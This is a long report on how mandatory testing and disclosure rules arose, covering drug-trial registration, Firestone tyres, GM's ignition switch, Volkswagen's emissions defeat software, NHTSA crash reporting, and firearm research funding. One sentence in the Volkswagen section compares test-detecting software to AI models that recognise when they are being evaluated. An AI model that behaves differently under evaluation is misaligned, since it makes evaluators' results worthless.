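Members of Congress introduced a bill in October 2004 to make it compulsory to register trials and report their results, but it did not pass. Maine passed its own disclosure law in 2005. In 2007 Congress had to renew the FDA's authority to collect the drug company fees that fund its reviews, which was due to expire at the end of September. The companies wanted the renewal because the fees pay for faster decisions. Supporters of disclosure attached their provisions to the renewal bill a few months after the Avandia report. The House passed it 405 to 7, and President Bush signed it on 27 September.

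The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act covers most trials of drugs and medical devices, except the earliest, small-scale ones. The organisation responsible must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must normally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main measure, whether or not a journal publishes them. Violations can bring penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and researchers with federal grants can lose their funding.

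Congress addressed the objection about trade secrets mostly by letting companies delay disclosure. A company testing a drug that the FDA had not yet approved could wait until after approval to post its results, and the registration of an unapproved device stayed hidden from the public until the FDA cleared the device. These delays protected companies while they were developing a product. But if a company abandoned a drug, the statute did not itself require it to post the results, even though they might have served as a warning to others working on something similar. Congress left that question to a later regulation.

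The statute requires summary tables in a standard format, rather than each patient's records, to limit misreading. The tables must report the measures the company registered, which makes it harder to promote a lucky secondary result. Congress also told officials to require plain-language summaries only if they could be written without being misleading or promotional.

Drug companies got preemption as part of the law, as the chemical industry did nine years later. Once the federal results database was running, states could no longer set their own requirements for registering trials or posting results, so Maine's law lost its force.

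Publication of antidepressant trials improved, although many organisations later missed the statute's deadlines. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the original comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Inflation of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. With only four drugs, the study cannot separate the effects of the statute, the journals' rule and other changes, such as the much larger size of the newer trials. But five of the unpublished trials were negative trials of the same drug, vilazodone, and none of the five was in a public register, which suggests that registration helped.

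## Cars: keeping defects below the reporting line

Trial registers let outsiders notice when a drug company has run a trial without publishing it, but nobody can register a car's failures in advance. The manufacturer learns of them after the sale, through warranty repairs, letters and lawsuits, and usually nobody else sees all of them.

Suppose a carmaker has sold 500,000 cars of one model, and each year 60 owners complain that the engine cuts out while they are driving. Four of them are hurt and sue. The company settles with each separately, on condition that they keep its documents secret. Dealers repair the other 56 cars and record the fault as an inconvenience. Because 60 is a tiny share of 500,000, nobody at the company ever decides that the model has a safety defect. If the law covers only safety defects, the company doesn't have to report the fault, even though it knows more about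 it than anyone else.

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, as later amended, a manufacturer must warn owners and provide a remedy if it decides that a vehicle or part has a safety defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can also make that decision, but it has to prove its case if the manufacturer disagrees. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) cites a 1975 ruling that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which need not be a large percentage of those sold. But until 2000, NHTSA could not easily tell when a product had crossed this fairly low threshold, because manufacturers did not routinely have to send it their claims and complaints.

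### Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers

During the 1990s Firestone supplied tyres for the Ford Explorer, America's most popular sport utility vehicle. The tread and outer steel belt of some of these tyres came off at high speed, which could cause the driver to lose control.

Between 1995 and mid-2000 Firestone received more than 1,600 lawsuits and claims over tyres it later recalled, according to a statement at hearings of the House Committee on Commerce (2001). Firestone said it had not looked for trends because there were too few claims to analyse. This was hard to believe, because Goodyear routinely analysed its own claims and the committee had records showing that some people at Firestone had analysed theirs for 1998. They had found that tyres from the Decatur, Illinois, plant drew the most claims.

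Ford said it did not see Firestone's claims data until July 2000. It explained that tyres were the only part of a new vehicle that carmakers did not cover with their own warranty (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, *Firestone Tire Recall*, 2001). Injured customers also had trouble getting the data. Time's *When Tires Kill* (2001) reports that the lawyer for the family of a 14-year-old girl who died in 1998 won a court order for Firestone to hand over complaints and documents from earlier lawsuits. Keith Bradsher reported in the *New York Times* in 2001 that several plaintiffs' lawyers had noticed the pattern in 1996 but did not tell NHTSA, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would weaken their cases.

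An insurance analyst found the pattern with far less data than Firestone had. In July 1998 Sam Boyden of State Farm emailed NHTSA about 21 tyre failures, 14 of them on Explorers. In 1999 he phoned twice to report another 45. NHTSA did not investigate. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the first hearing, said the agency apparently never responded, but according to a case study from Auburn University, it thanked him. NHTSA had some excuse, since from 1991 to 1999 it recorded only 46 reports of failures among about 47 million tyres. It would probably have judged the risk differently if it had also seen Firestone's claims data.

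Meanwhile, Ford was receiving reports of similar failures from Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries in 1997, and later from Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. In 1998 someone at a Saudi Ford dealership wrote to ask Firestone's dealer whether there had to be a death before anyone acted. Firestone blamed underinflated tyres, bad repairs and long use. Ford nevertheless began replacing the tyres overseas free of charge in 1999. According to a memo from that year, Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about notifying Saudi customers, partly because they thought the companies would then have to notify the US government, since Firestone sold the same product in the United States. Ford did not tell NHTSA about the foreign replacements until the summer of 2000.

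Ford and Firestone collected 243 tyres from 63 vehicles in the hot American south-west, but cut open only seven. Six of the seven had begun to separate inside. In April 2000 Firestone told Ford that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies", and Ford was about to close its investigation.

In February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report on the crashes. Consumers then began calling NHTSA, which opened an investigation on 2 May. In late July Ford obtained Firestone's claims data, and within days the analysis showed the problem clearly. On 9 August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, although it estimated that fewer than half were still in use.

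By September 2001 NHTSA had complaints linking the recalled tyres and similar Firestone models to 192 deaths and more than 500 injuries. These were allegations, and publicity had probably encouraged people to report older crashes. Firestone's own claims, counted in March 2001, involved 74 deaths.

### The TREAD Act

The House committee held its first hearing on 6 September 2000. The House passed the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) on 10 October, the Senate passed it the next day, and President Clinton signed it on 1 November.

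A manufacturer now had to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding to conduct a safety recall abroad on a product like one it sold in the United States. The Act also ordered NHTSA to write "early warning" rules requiring companies to report signs of possible defects, whether or not they believed one existed. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) set out what larger vehicle manufacturers had to submit every quarter, beginning with the second quarter of 2003.

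| Subject | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Details of each US incident in a claim, or in a notice blaming a possible defect; foreign deaths if a claim involves the same or a similar product |
| Injuries | Details of each US incident in a claim, or in a notice blaming a possible defect |
| Property damage | Number of claims, for specified parts and systems |
| Consumer complaints | Number, for specified parts and systems |
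| Warranty claims | Number, for specified parts and systems |
| Field reports from staff, dealers and fleet owners | Number, with copies of certain reports that did not come from dealers |
| Production | Number of vehicles, by model and model year |

Manufacturers also had to send NHTSA monthly copies of their messages to dealers and owners about recalls, repair campaigns and similar matters. NHTSA can use the production figures to turn the other counts into rates.

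The rules had gaps. Tyre manufacturers had to report warranty adjustments but not consumer complaints or field reports. Most parts makers, and vehicle makers that sold fewer than 500 of a type a year, had to report only deaths. Congress also barred NHTSA from using the rules to require records of information that a company did not possess. The early-warning rules therefore required companies to report information they already had but not to run tests, although the Act separately required NHTSA to update its tyre standards, which dated from 1968.

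The Act capped civil penalties at $15 million for a related series of violations. Admitting a serious defect could cost far more. One investment bank estimated that the Firestone recall and lawsuits could cost up to $2.7 billion. But anyone who deliberately misled NHTSA about a defect that had killed or seriously injured someone could now go to prison for up to 15 years. A safe harbour protected people who had not known that their violation would lead to death or serious injury and who corrected it within a reasonable time.

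### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars in early 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch that some of its engineers had known about for more than a decade. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and cut the power steering and power brakes. In 2004 a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

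GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall took so long. According to passages of his report quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, GM treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience". Its engineers thought that a driver could still steer to the side of the road. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers did not realise the airbags would also stop working when the key slipped. Because they saw no danger, GM's committees debated whether any possible repair was worth the money.

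In 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch approved a stronger one but kept the same part number. GM's investigators then struggled for years to explain why crash data for newer cars looked so different. They learned of the change only in 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

Valukas attributed much of the delay to ignorance and poor organisation. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* called his report damage control. It pointed out that GM had lost a court case in the 1970s over whether a loss of engine power was a safety defect, and that stalling had since led to more than 300 recalls. This history is a good reason to doubt that the company as a whole thought stalls were harmless, though individual engineers may have. The statement also says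 GM had reported 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models to NHTSA, which never opened a formal defect investigation.

GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths, and later 15. A compensation fund it set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

In May 2014 GM paid $35 million for reporting the defect late, the most NHTSA could then demand. In September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred criminal charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). The Transportation Department's inspector general, in *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, notes that GM admitted failing to disclose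 the defect from spring 2012 to about February 2014. That covers only about the last two years of the delay, so GM could still say that it had not recognised a safety defect before then.

### Volkswagen's diesels

GM's engineers misclassified a hazard they had not looked for, whereas Volkswagen knew regulators would measure its cars' exhaust and designed the cars to pass the tests.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. European diesels were emitting much more nitrogen oxide, which irritates the lungs and forms smog, on the road than in laboratory tests. The ICCT hoped to show that cars built for stricter American limits did not have this problem.

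The university's engineers loaded portable analysers into a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and connected them to the exhaust pipes. They drove the cars on motorways, city streets and hills around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW was generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route.

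The study, published in May 2014, did not accuse anyone of cheating. It covered only three cars, and a car can pollute more on the road than in a laboratory for innocent reasons, such as steep hills and hard acceleration. But the BMW mostly met the limit on the same kinds of road, and both Volkswagens met it in a California state laboratory.

When California's regulators asked Volkswagen to explain its cars' high emissions, the company blamed technical problems. It recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014, but emissions were still too high when the regulators tested them again. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. The cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive to recognise a laboratory test, and turned the emission controls down at other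 times. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

American regulators had seen this trick in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled charges that their engines ran cleanly in the official test but polluted heavily on the motorway. West Virginia University developed its expertise in portable measurement partly through work that followed from those settlements. Even so, regulators kept relying mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

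The European Commission had been developing an on-road test since 2011, before the scandal broke, and the scandal made the test harder for carmakers to resist. From September 2017 new diesel models had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on city, rural and motorway roads, and from 2019 all new cars did. Governments weakened the test by letting cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which they later reduced to about 1.4 times. Diesels approved under the new rules have generally been much cleaner in real traffic than earlier ones. An on-road test is harder to recognise than a laboratory test, but it still has fixed rules about temperature, altitude and driving style that a manufacturer could exploit. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a model can detect that it is being tested.

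### Crash reports for automated driving

Early-warning data reaches NHTSA only once a quarter, which is slow for software that a company may change every few weeks. In June 2021 the agency issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required companies to report individual crashes promptly. It sent the order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA could already order companies to answer questions, so it did not need a new statute.

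The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control the speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The same deadline applies to a crash involving an automated driving system if any vehicle needed towing. The company must report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated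 vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The five days begin when the company learns of an alleged crash, even from an unverified news story. The deadline applies whether or not the company has decided that its system was defective or caused the crash. This largely removes the discretion that let GM treat stalls as an inconvenience.

A company can still leave out the most important facts. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise omitted the dragging from its reports to NHTSA. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

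Manufacturers have objected mainly to the work involved. The original order gave them one day to report serious crashes. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that in 2023 NHTSA allowed five days for some less serious ones, partly in response to industry concerns. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the order, a rule Tesla disliked. NHTSA kept the order, but the 2025 amendment dropped the one-day deadline, and the damage threshold now excludes many minor collisions. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes just because a car needed towing, file a monthly report when they have no crashes, or duplicate another company's report.

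The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), then asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, and disputed NHTSA's estimate of the burden. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejected both points. It estimates that each report takes two hours and that 110 companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. That averages about 175 hours per company, or roughly a month of one employee's time. The estimate may be low for complicated crashes, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for the order to become a serious expense for a big carmaker.

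According to Reuters, Tesla objected that the published data misled consumers. The objection has some merit. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, while many competitors may not hear about a crash unless a customer complains. A company that monitors its cars closely will therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are equally dangerous but less closely monitored. The order also does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

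In 2026, several organisations asked NHTSA to fill such gaps. The agency refused to require mileage. It said that the order exists to identify crashes worth investigating, not to compare companies, and that investigators can request mileage later. It also refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. Its position on mileage is reasonable for deciding which crashes to follow up, but without it the public cannot use the data to judge whether one system is safer than another. For ordinary cars, NHTSA's early-warning rules have long required production figures, which make a rough comparison possible.

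Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in the filings but questions how much the public can learn from redacted records. A report that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash, and readers would often look to the written account to find out.

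The 2025 order runs until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* said NHTSA would propose a permanent version in November 2025, but in May 2026 the agency was still planning it. By July the government was also working on rules for how automated vehicles should behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

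The order may have been legally weaker for part of 2026. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information, and companies do not have to respond to a request that lacks it. In March NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection, but by May it was asking the budget office to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests the approval lapsed in between.

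## Which political conditions ended the resistance

Companies that oppose mandatory measurement usually start with an advantage. Suppose a testing rule would cost ten companies $5 million each and save 100 million customers $1 each. The rule would save $100 million and cost $50 million, so it is worth having. But each company has a good reason to pay lobbyists to stop it, and no customer has much reason to fight for a dollar.

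The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups whose members each gain a little tend to stay unorganised, because people benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped. As Melnick explains, the argument extends easily to pollution, since millions of people want clean air while the cost of regulation falls mostly on a small number of companies.

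The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this pattern of concentrated costs and widely spread benefits "entrepreneurial politics". Passing such a rule usually takes a senator, journalist or campaigner who can rouse the public on behalf of people who have not organised. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen policies that make organisations publish information, quotes Wilson's remark that it may seem astonishing that such regulation ever passes.

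Public pressure for measurement rules is also hard to build because people exposed to an untested chemical do not know whether it has hurt them. They therefore have little reason to organise, unlike people who live under a smoking chimney, who know they have a grievance.

### Disasters and policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to explain how governments come to act. He argued that problems, proposals and the political mood develop more or less separately. Occasionally all three come together, and a new law is possible for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. Most windows close with nothing done. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so someone may need to have prepared one in advance.

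A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Thomas Birkland's stricter 1997 definition of such an event. It must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm or threaten a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. This excludes a cancer that appears twenty years after exposure. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 fits the definition well, and it ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil spill law.

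Many disasters lead to no change in policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters did not generally improve their disaster-risk policies more than other countries did. Floods and earthquakes have no manufacturer to blame or to lobby against new rules, so the result may not apply to products. But it is a good reason to doubt a theory based only on disasters that people remember because a law followed.

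Fung and colleagues found that disclosure laws often begin in a crisis and lose support as the crisis fades. The laws do better when organised groups use the information, or when some of the companies that must disclose come to benefit. Some food manufacturers, for example, came to support national nutrition labels because they preferred one standard to several state ones and could use the labels to sell healthier products.

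### Six conditions

These theories and the histories of the four industries suggest six conditions that might help a mandate pass.

- A disaster with identifiable victims: the product killed or injured people whom newspapers could name or locate, and the public connected the harm with the product.
- A draft: someone had written a detailed version of the requirement before the event that made it urgent, or at least a year before it passed if there was no such event.
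- Measurement by outsiders: someone other than the companies measured the hazard, or counted how much nobody had measured, and published the result.
- Forced documents: a court, a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer made a company reveal records it had kept private.
- Rules elsewhere: companies faced differing state or foreign requirements and could gain from a single national rule.
- A gatekeeper or a split: a journal, insurer or large buyer insisted on measurement, or companies in the industry turned against each other.

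Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful interests oppose a rule that would benefit the public, the rule's supporters may do best to set another powerful interest against them.

The table shows which of the six conditions were present for each of twelve mandates. The years run from the first prominent public warning about the hazard or the lack of measurement. "Part" means a condition was weak or indirect, and a dash means it was absent or had no obvious influence.

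| Mandate | First public warning | Years | Disaster | Draft | Outsiders | Documents | Rules elsewhere | Gatekeeper or split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* tests on carcasses, US, 1996 | 1982, outbreaks from hamburgers | 14 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| BSE tests on older cattle, EU, 2001 | 1987, disease described in British cattle | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Part | – |
| Raw milk samples for bird flu, US, 2024 | 2024, first infected herds | Under 1 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
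| Toxics Release Inventory, US, 1986 | 1981, Philadelphia's right-to-know law | 5 | Yes | Part | – | – | Part | – |
| REACH chemical data, EU, 2006 | 1984, US count of untested chemicals | 22 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Wider power to order chemical tests, US, 2016 | 1984, the same count | 32 | – | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | – |
| Safety tests for drugs, US, 1938 | 1933, campaign for a new drug law | 5 | Yes | Part | Yes | – | – | – |
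| Proof that drugs work, US, 1962 | 1959, Senate hearings | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Part |
| Trial registration and results, US, 2007 | 1986, study of ovarian cancer trials | 21 | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early-warning data on cars, US, 2000 | 2000, television report on Firestone tyres | Under 1 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| On-road emissions tests, EU, 2017 | 2011, high emissions outside the laboratory | 6 | – | Yes | Yes | Part | – | – |
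| Crash reports for automated driving, US, 2021 | 2016, first publicly known Autopilot death | 5 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |

### Which conditions recur

Outsiders measured something in eleven of the twelve cases, partly because somebody nearly always investigates a disaster. But the eleven include the two chemical testing laws, where there was no single disaster and reformers relied heavily on counts of untested chemicals. With bird flu in milk, outside measurement was the only condition present. The Department of Agriculture already had the power to demand samples, so it did not need Congress to act.

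The seven mandates that clearly followed a disaster came a median of 5 years after the first warning, compared with 21 years for the other five. Once a disaster had become news, Congress could act quickly. It passed the 1938 drug law about nine months after Elixir Sulfanilamide went on sale, the 1962 amendments less than three months after thalidomide reached the front page of the *Washington Post*, and the TREAD Act about eight months after the Houston television report on Firestone tyres.

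Four mandates had no earlier draft. Agencies issued three of them under existing powers. The fourth was the TREAD Act, in which Congress told the car safety regulator to work out most of the reporting rules later. An earlier draft therefore seems to matter most when legislators have to settle the details themselves.

In the table, forced documents, rules elsewhere, and gatekeepers or splits each appear only alongside at least two other conditions. The history of drug trials shows why each may be too weak alone. The New York lawsuit over paroxetine bound only one company, Maine's law covered only one small state, and the journals could not make anyone publish results.

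### Timing and content

Disasters mostly affected when a law passed, while its requirements depended more on which proposals were available. After thalidomide, companies had to prove that their drugs worked, mainly because Senator Kefauver's bill already included that requirement. Bhopal was a sudden accident, yet it also led to annual reports of routine pollution, which right-to-know campaigners had wanted for years.

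Documents that companies were forced to release could also shape the details of a law. The duty to report foreign recalls, for example, was a response to what investigators learned about Ford's tyre replacements overseas. State laws had a more predictable effect. In both 2007 and 2016, companies facing differing state laws got a national law that overrode many of them. The state laws probably also made the companies more willing to accept a national law, but by then reformers had been complaining about the missing data for about two decades or more.

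These comparisons depend on debatable choices. The Firestone delay would be four years rather than less than one if counted from 1996, when several plaintiffs' lawyers noticed the pattern and kept quiet. The BSE delay would be five years rather than 14 if counted from 1996, when Britain announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Several of the "Part" entries could reasonably be "Yes" or a dash.

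The conditions also overlap. A disaster leads to lawsuits, which produce documents, which may set companies against each other. The importance of a draft or a disaster is also easier to notice after a law has passed. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) accepts that Birkland's own theory has this problem, because nobody can know how much attention an event will attract until they see what follows.

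Nine of the twelve mandates are American. American courts give plaintiffs unusually wide access to company documents, and American states can pass their own product laws, so two of the conditions may be less common in other countries. More seriously, the table includes only famous cases in which measurement became mandatory. Cases in which no mandate followed would better test whether a disaster is enough to produce one.

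### Firearm injury research

In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a study of homicides in the home. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had funded it. After adjusting for other differences, they found that households with a gun had 2.7 times the odds of a homicide at home. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, said the CDC was using science to campaign for gun control and pressed Congress to stop it.

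The complaint had some basis. Kellermann's study could not rule out that people bought guns because they were already in danger, and the head of the CDC's injury centre had said he wanted to change how Americans saw guns, as health campaigns had done with cigarettes. These problems justified funding better studies and keeping officials out of politics, but not ending the research.

In 1996, with the NRA's support, Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to a spending bill. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the sentence barred the CDC from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". Lawmakers also took away about $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injury research. CDC officials had good reason to fear another cut and largely stopped funding the research, though the sentence did not forbid it. By 2011 Congress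 had extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research.

*Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Justice Department's research arm kept funding studies of guns and crime. But *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications on gun violence fell for about a decade from around 2000, across the social, clinical and life sciences.

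Repeated disasters with identifiable victims occurred during those years. Gunmen killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, 32 at Virginia Tech in 2007 and 26 at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Dickey, by then out of Congress, had changed his mind and publicly called for more research in 2012. In January 2013 President Obama directed the CDC and other agencies to study the causes of gun violence. The NIH then used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*. But Congress refused to give the CDC the money Obama requested.

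Firearm research had repeated disasters to prompt it, proposals to fund it, and academics who kept measuring what they could. But it had no gatekeeper, and its opponents were not significantly divided. The courts also helped less than in other industries, because a 2005 law protected gun manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Elsewhere, lawsuits against manufacturers had revealed what DuPont knew about PFOA and what Firestone knew about its tyres.

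School shootings also did not clearly show that research was missing. The elixir deaths, by contrast, proved that a company had sold a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. After a school shooting, people argue about guns, mental illness and school security, and few ask what research is missing. DeLeo and colleagues use school shootings as an example of events that attract attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Most gun deaths also attract little national attention. About 44,000 Americans died from gunshots in 2024, more than half of them by suicide.

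The change came after another school shooting killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. The next month, Congress stated in a document accompanying a spending law that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Democrats won control of the House of Representatives that November. In December 2019, Congress agreed to provide $25 million for 2020, split equally between the CDC and the NIH, but left Dickey's sentence in the law. The compromise had taken 23 years and imposed no direct costs on gun owners or manufacturers.

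Research grew quickly once the money returned. According to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, the two agencies awarded more than $150 million for firearm injury research between 2020 and 2022, although the long gap had left researchers with fragmented data. The funding still depends on a yearly vote. House Appropriations Committee Democrats reported that the House bill for 2026 would have eliminated the CDC's $12.5 million, but the final law kept it. The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a 2027 bill with the same cut, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026).

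Unlike in the other cases, Congress was restricting its own agencies here rather than deciding whether companies must test. This case therefore offers little evidence about how companies respond to a duty to test, but it is strong evidence that even many disasters may not be enough to restore measurement.

### Farm emissions and hospital errors

Supporters of reporting farm emissions started from an even better position than supporters of firearm research. The laws were already in force and a federal court had struck down the exemption for farms, but within a year of the ruling Congress excused farms from the federal reports.

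Gas from manure had killed farm workers, but usually one or a few at a time and never in an event that held national attention. No large buyer of meat or milk insisted on emissions figures, and no important group of farmers broke with the rest. Senators from both parties sponsored the exemption. Environmental groups won in court but did not have enough support in Congress to protect the ruling.

The opponents in both cases also differ from the handful of companies in Wilson's model. Farmers and gun owners are numerous, live in many congressional districts, and often care more about the issue than other voters do. A politician who opposes them may lose votes as well as donations. This could help explain why reform failed more easily in these cases than against tyre or drug companies, although two cases are too few to be sure.

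Fung and colleagues describe another failure. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a prestigious advisory body, called for a new system to disclose serious mistakes in American hospitals. Outsiders had now measured the hazard and proposed a remedy. Large employers such as General Electric and General Motors, which bought a lot of medical care for their workers, could have been powerful supporters. Doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed publishing figures for each hospital because they feared lawsuits and doubted that the figures could properly account for some hospitals treating sicker patients.

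The second objection was reasonable, but the large employers, who were among those most able to overcome it, set up their own groups to change how hospitals worked instead of pressing for a law. A gatekeeper that can get what it wants privately can therefore make a mandate less likely.

### Explanations that give disasters less weight

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. Other accounts give more credit to officials who prepare for years and use a disaster when it comes. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says Carpenter documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence over medicine.

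The 1938 law fits this account fairly well. According to FDA's *Part II*, Roosevelt's election had given the agency an administration willing to listen, and journalists and consumer organisations helped publicise the need for a new law. Junod's (2018) *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* describes how women's groups and the agency's exhibit of dangerous products built support before the elixir killed anyone. But the duty to test entered the bill only after the deaths.

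Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* attributes the earlier food and drugs law of 1906 to several causes. Some producers wanted rules that would hurt their competitors, and reformers wanted consumers to have better information about quality. Journalists and their allies in government influenced when the law passed. On this account, public outrage was partly a reaction to events, but interested people also helped create it.

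Long before the Firestone crashes, court rulings had changed what information the car safety regulator needed. Mashaw and Harfst recount in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress created the agency in 1966 mainly to write safety standards. Judges repeatedly ruled against its standards but supported its recalls, so by the mid-1980s it had largely given up writing rules and concentrated on recalling defective vehicles. An agency that relies on recalls needs early information about defects, and the Firestone disaster helped it get that information.

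A change in party control can also help end resistance. A bill to make drug companies register trials and report results failed after 2004, but similar provisions passed in 2007, after Democrats had taken control of Congress. Money for firearm research returned after the House changed parties in 2018. But a change of party was not always necessary. A Republican Congress passed the TREAD Act in October 2000, and a Democratic president signed it a week before that year's election. By then, companies' own documents and a rising count of deaths were already in the news.

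## How reporting duties weaken after they are passed

A new reporting law usually leaves much of the work to an agency, which has to write detailed rules, collect the reports and read them, often after public attention has moved on.

### Late rules

In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board to find out why chemical plants explode or leak, and told it to issue a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases. The Board began work in 1998 without such a rule and relied largely on news coverage and calls to a federal emergency hotline to learn of releases. In 2009 it outlined a possible rule and then dropped it. Public interest groups sued in 2017. *Feds Given 12 Months to Release Chemical Safety Rule* (Hayes, 2019) reports that a federal court found the 29-year delay unlawful and gave the Board a year to finish the rule.

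The Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020) met that deadline. It requires companies to report within eight hours any release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. According to JD Supra, the Board did not plan to refer reporting failures for enforcement during the first year. In *Weak Industrial Accident Emissions Rule Final But Not Effective*, a commentary from one of the groups behind the lawsuit, Dinerstein says the rule does almost nothing for chemical safety and falls short of what the Board considered in 2009.

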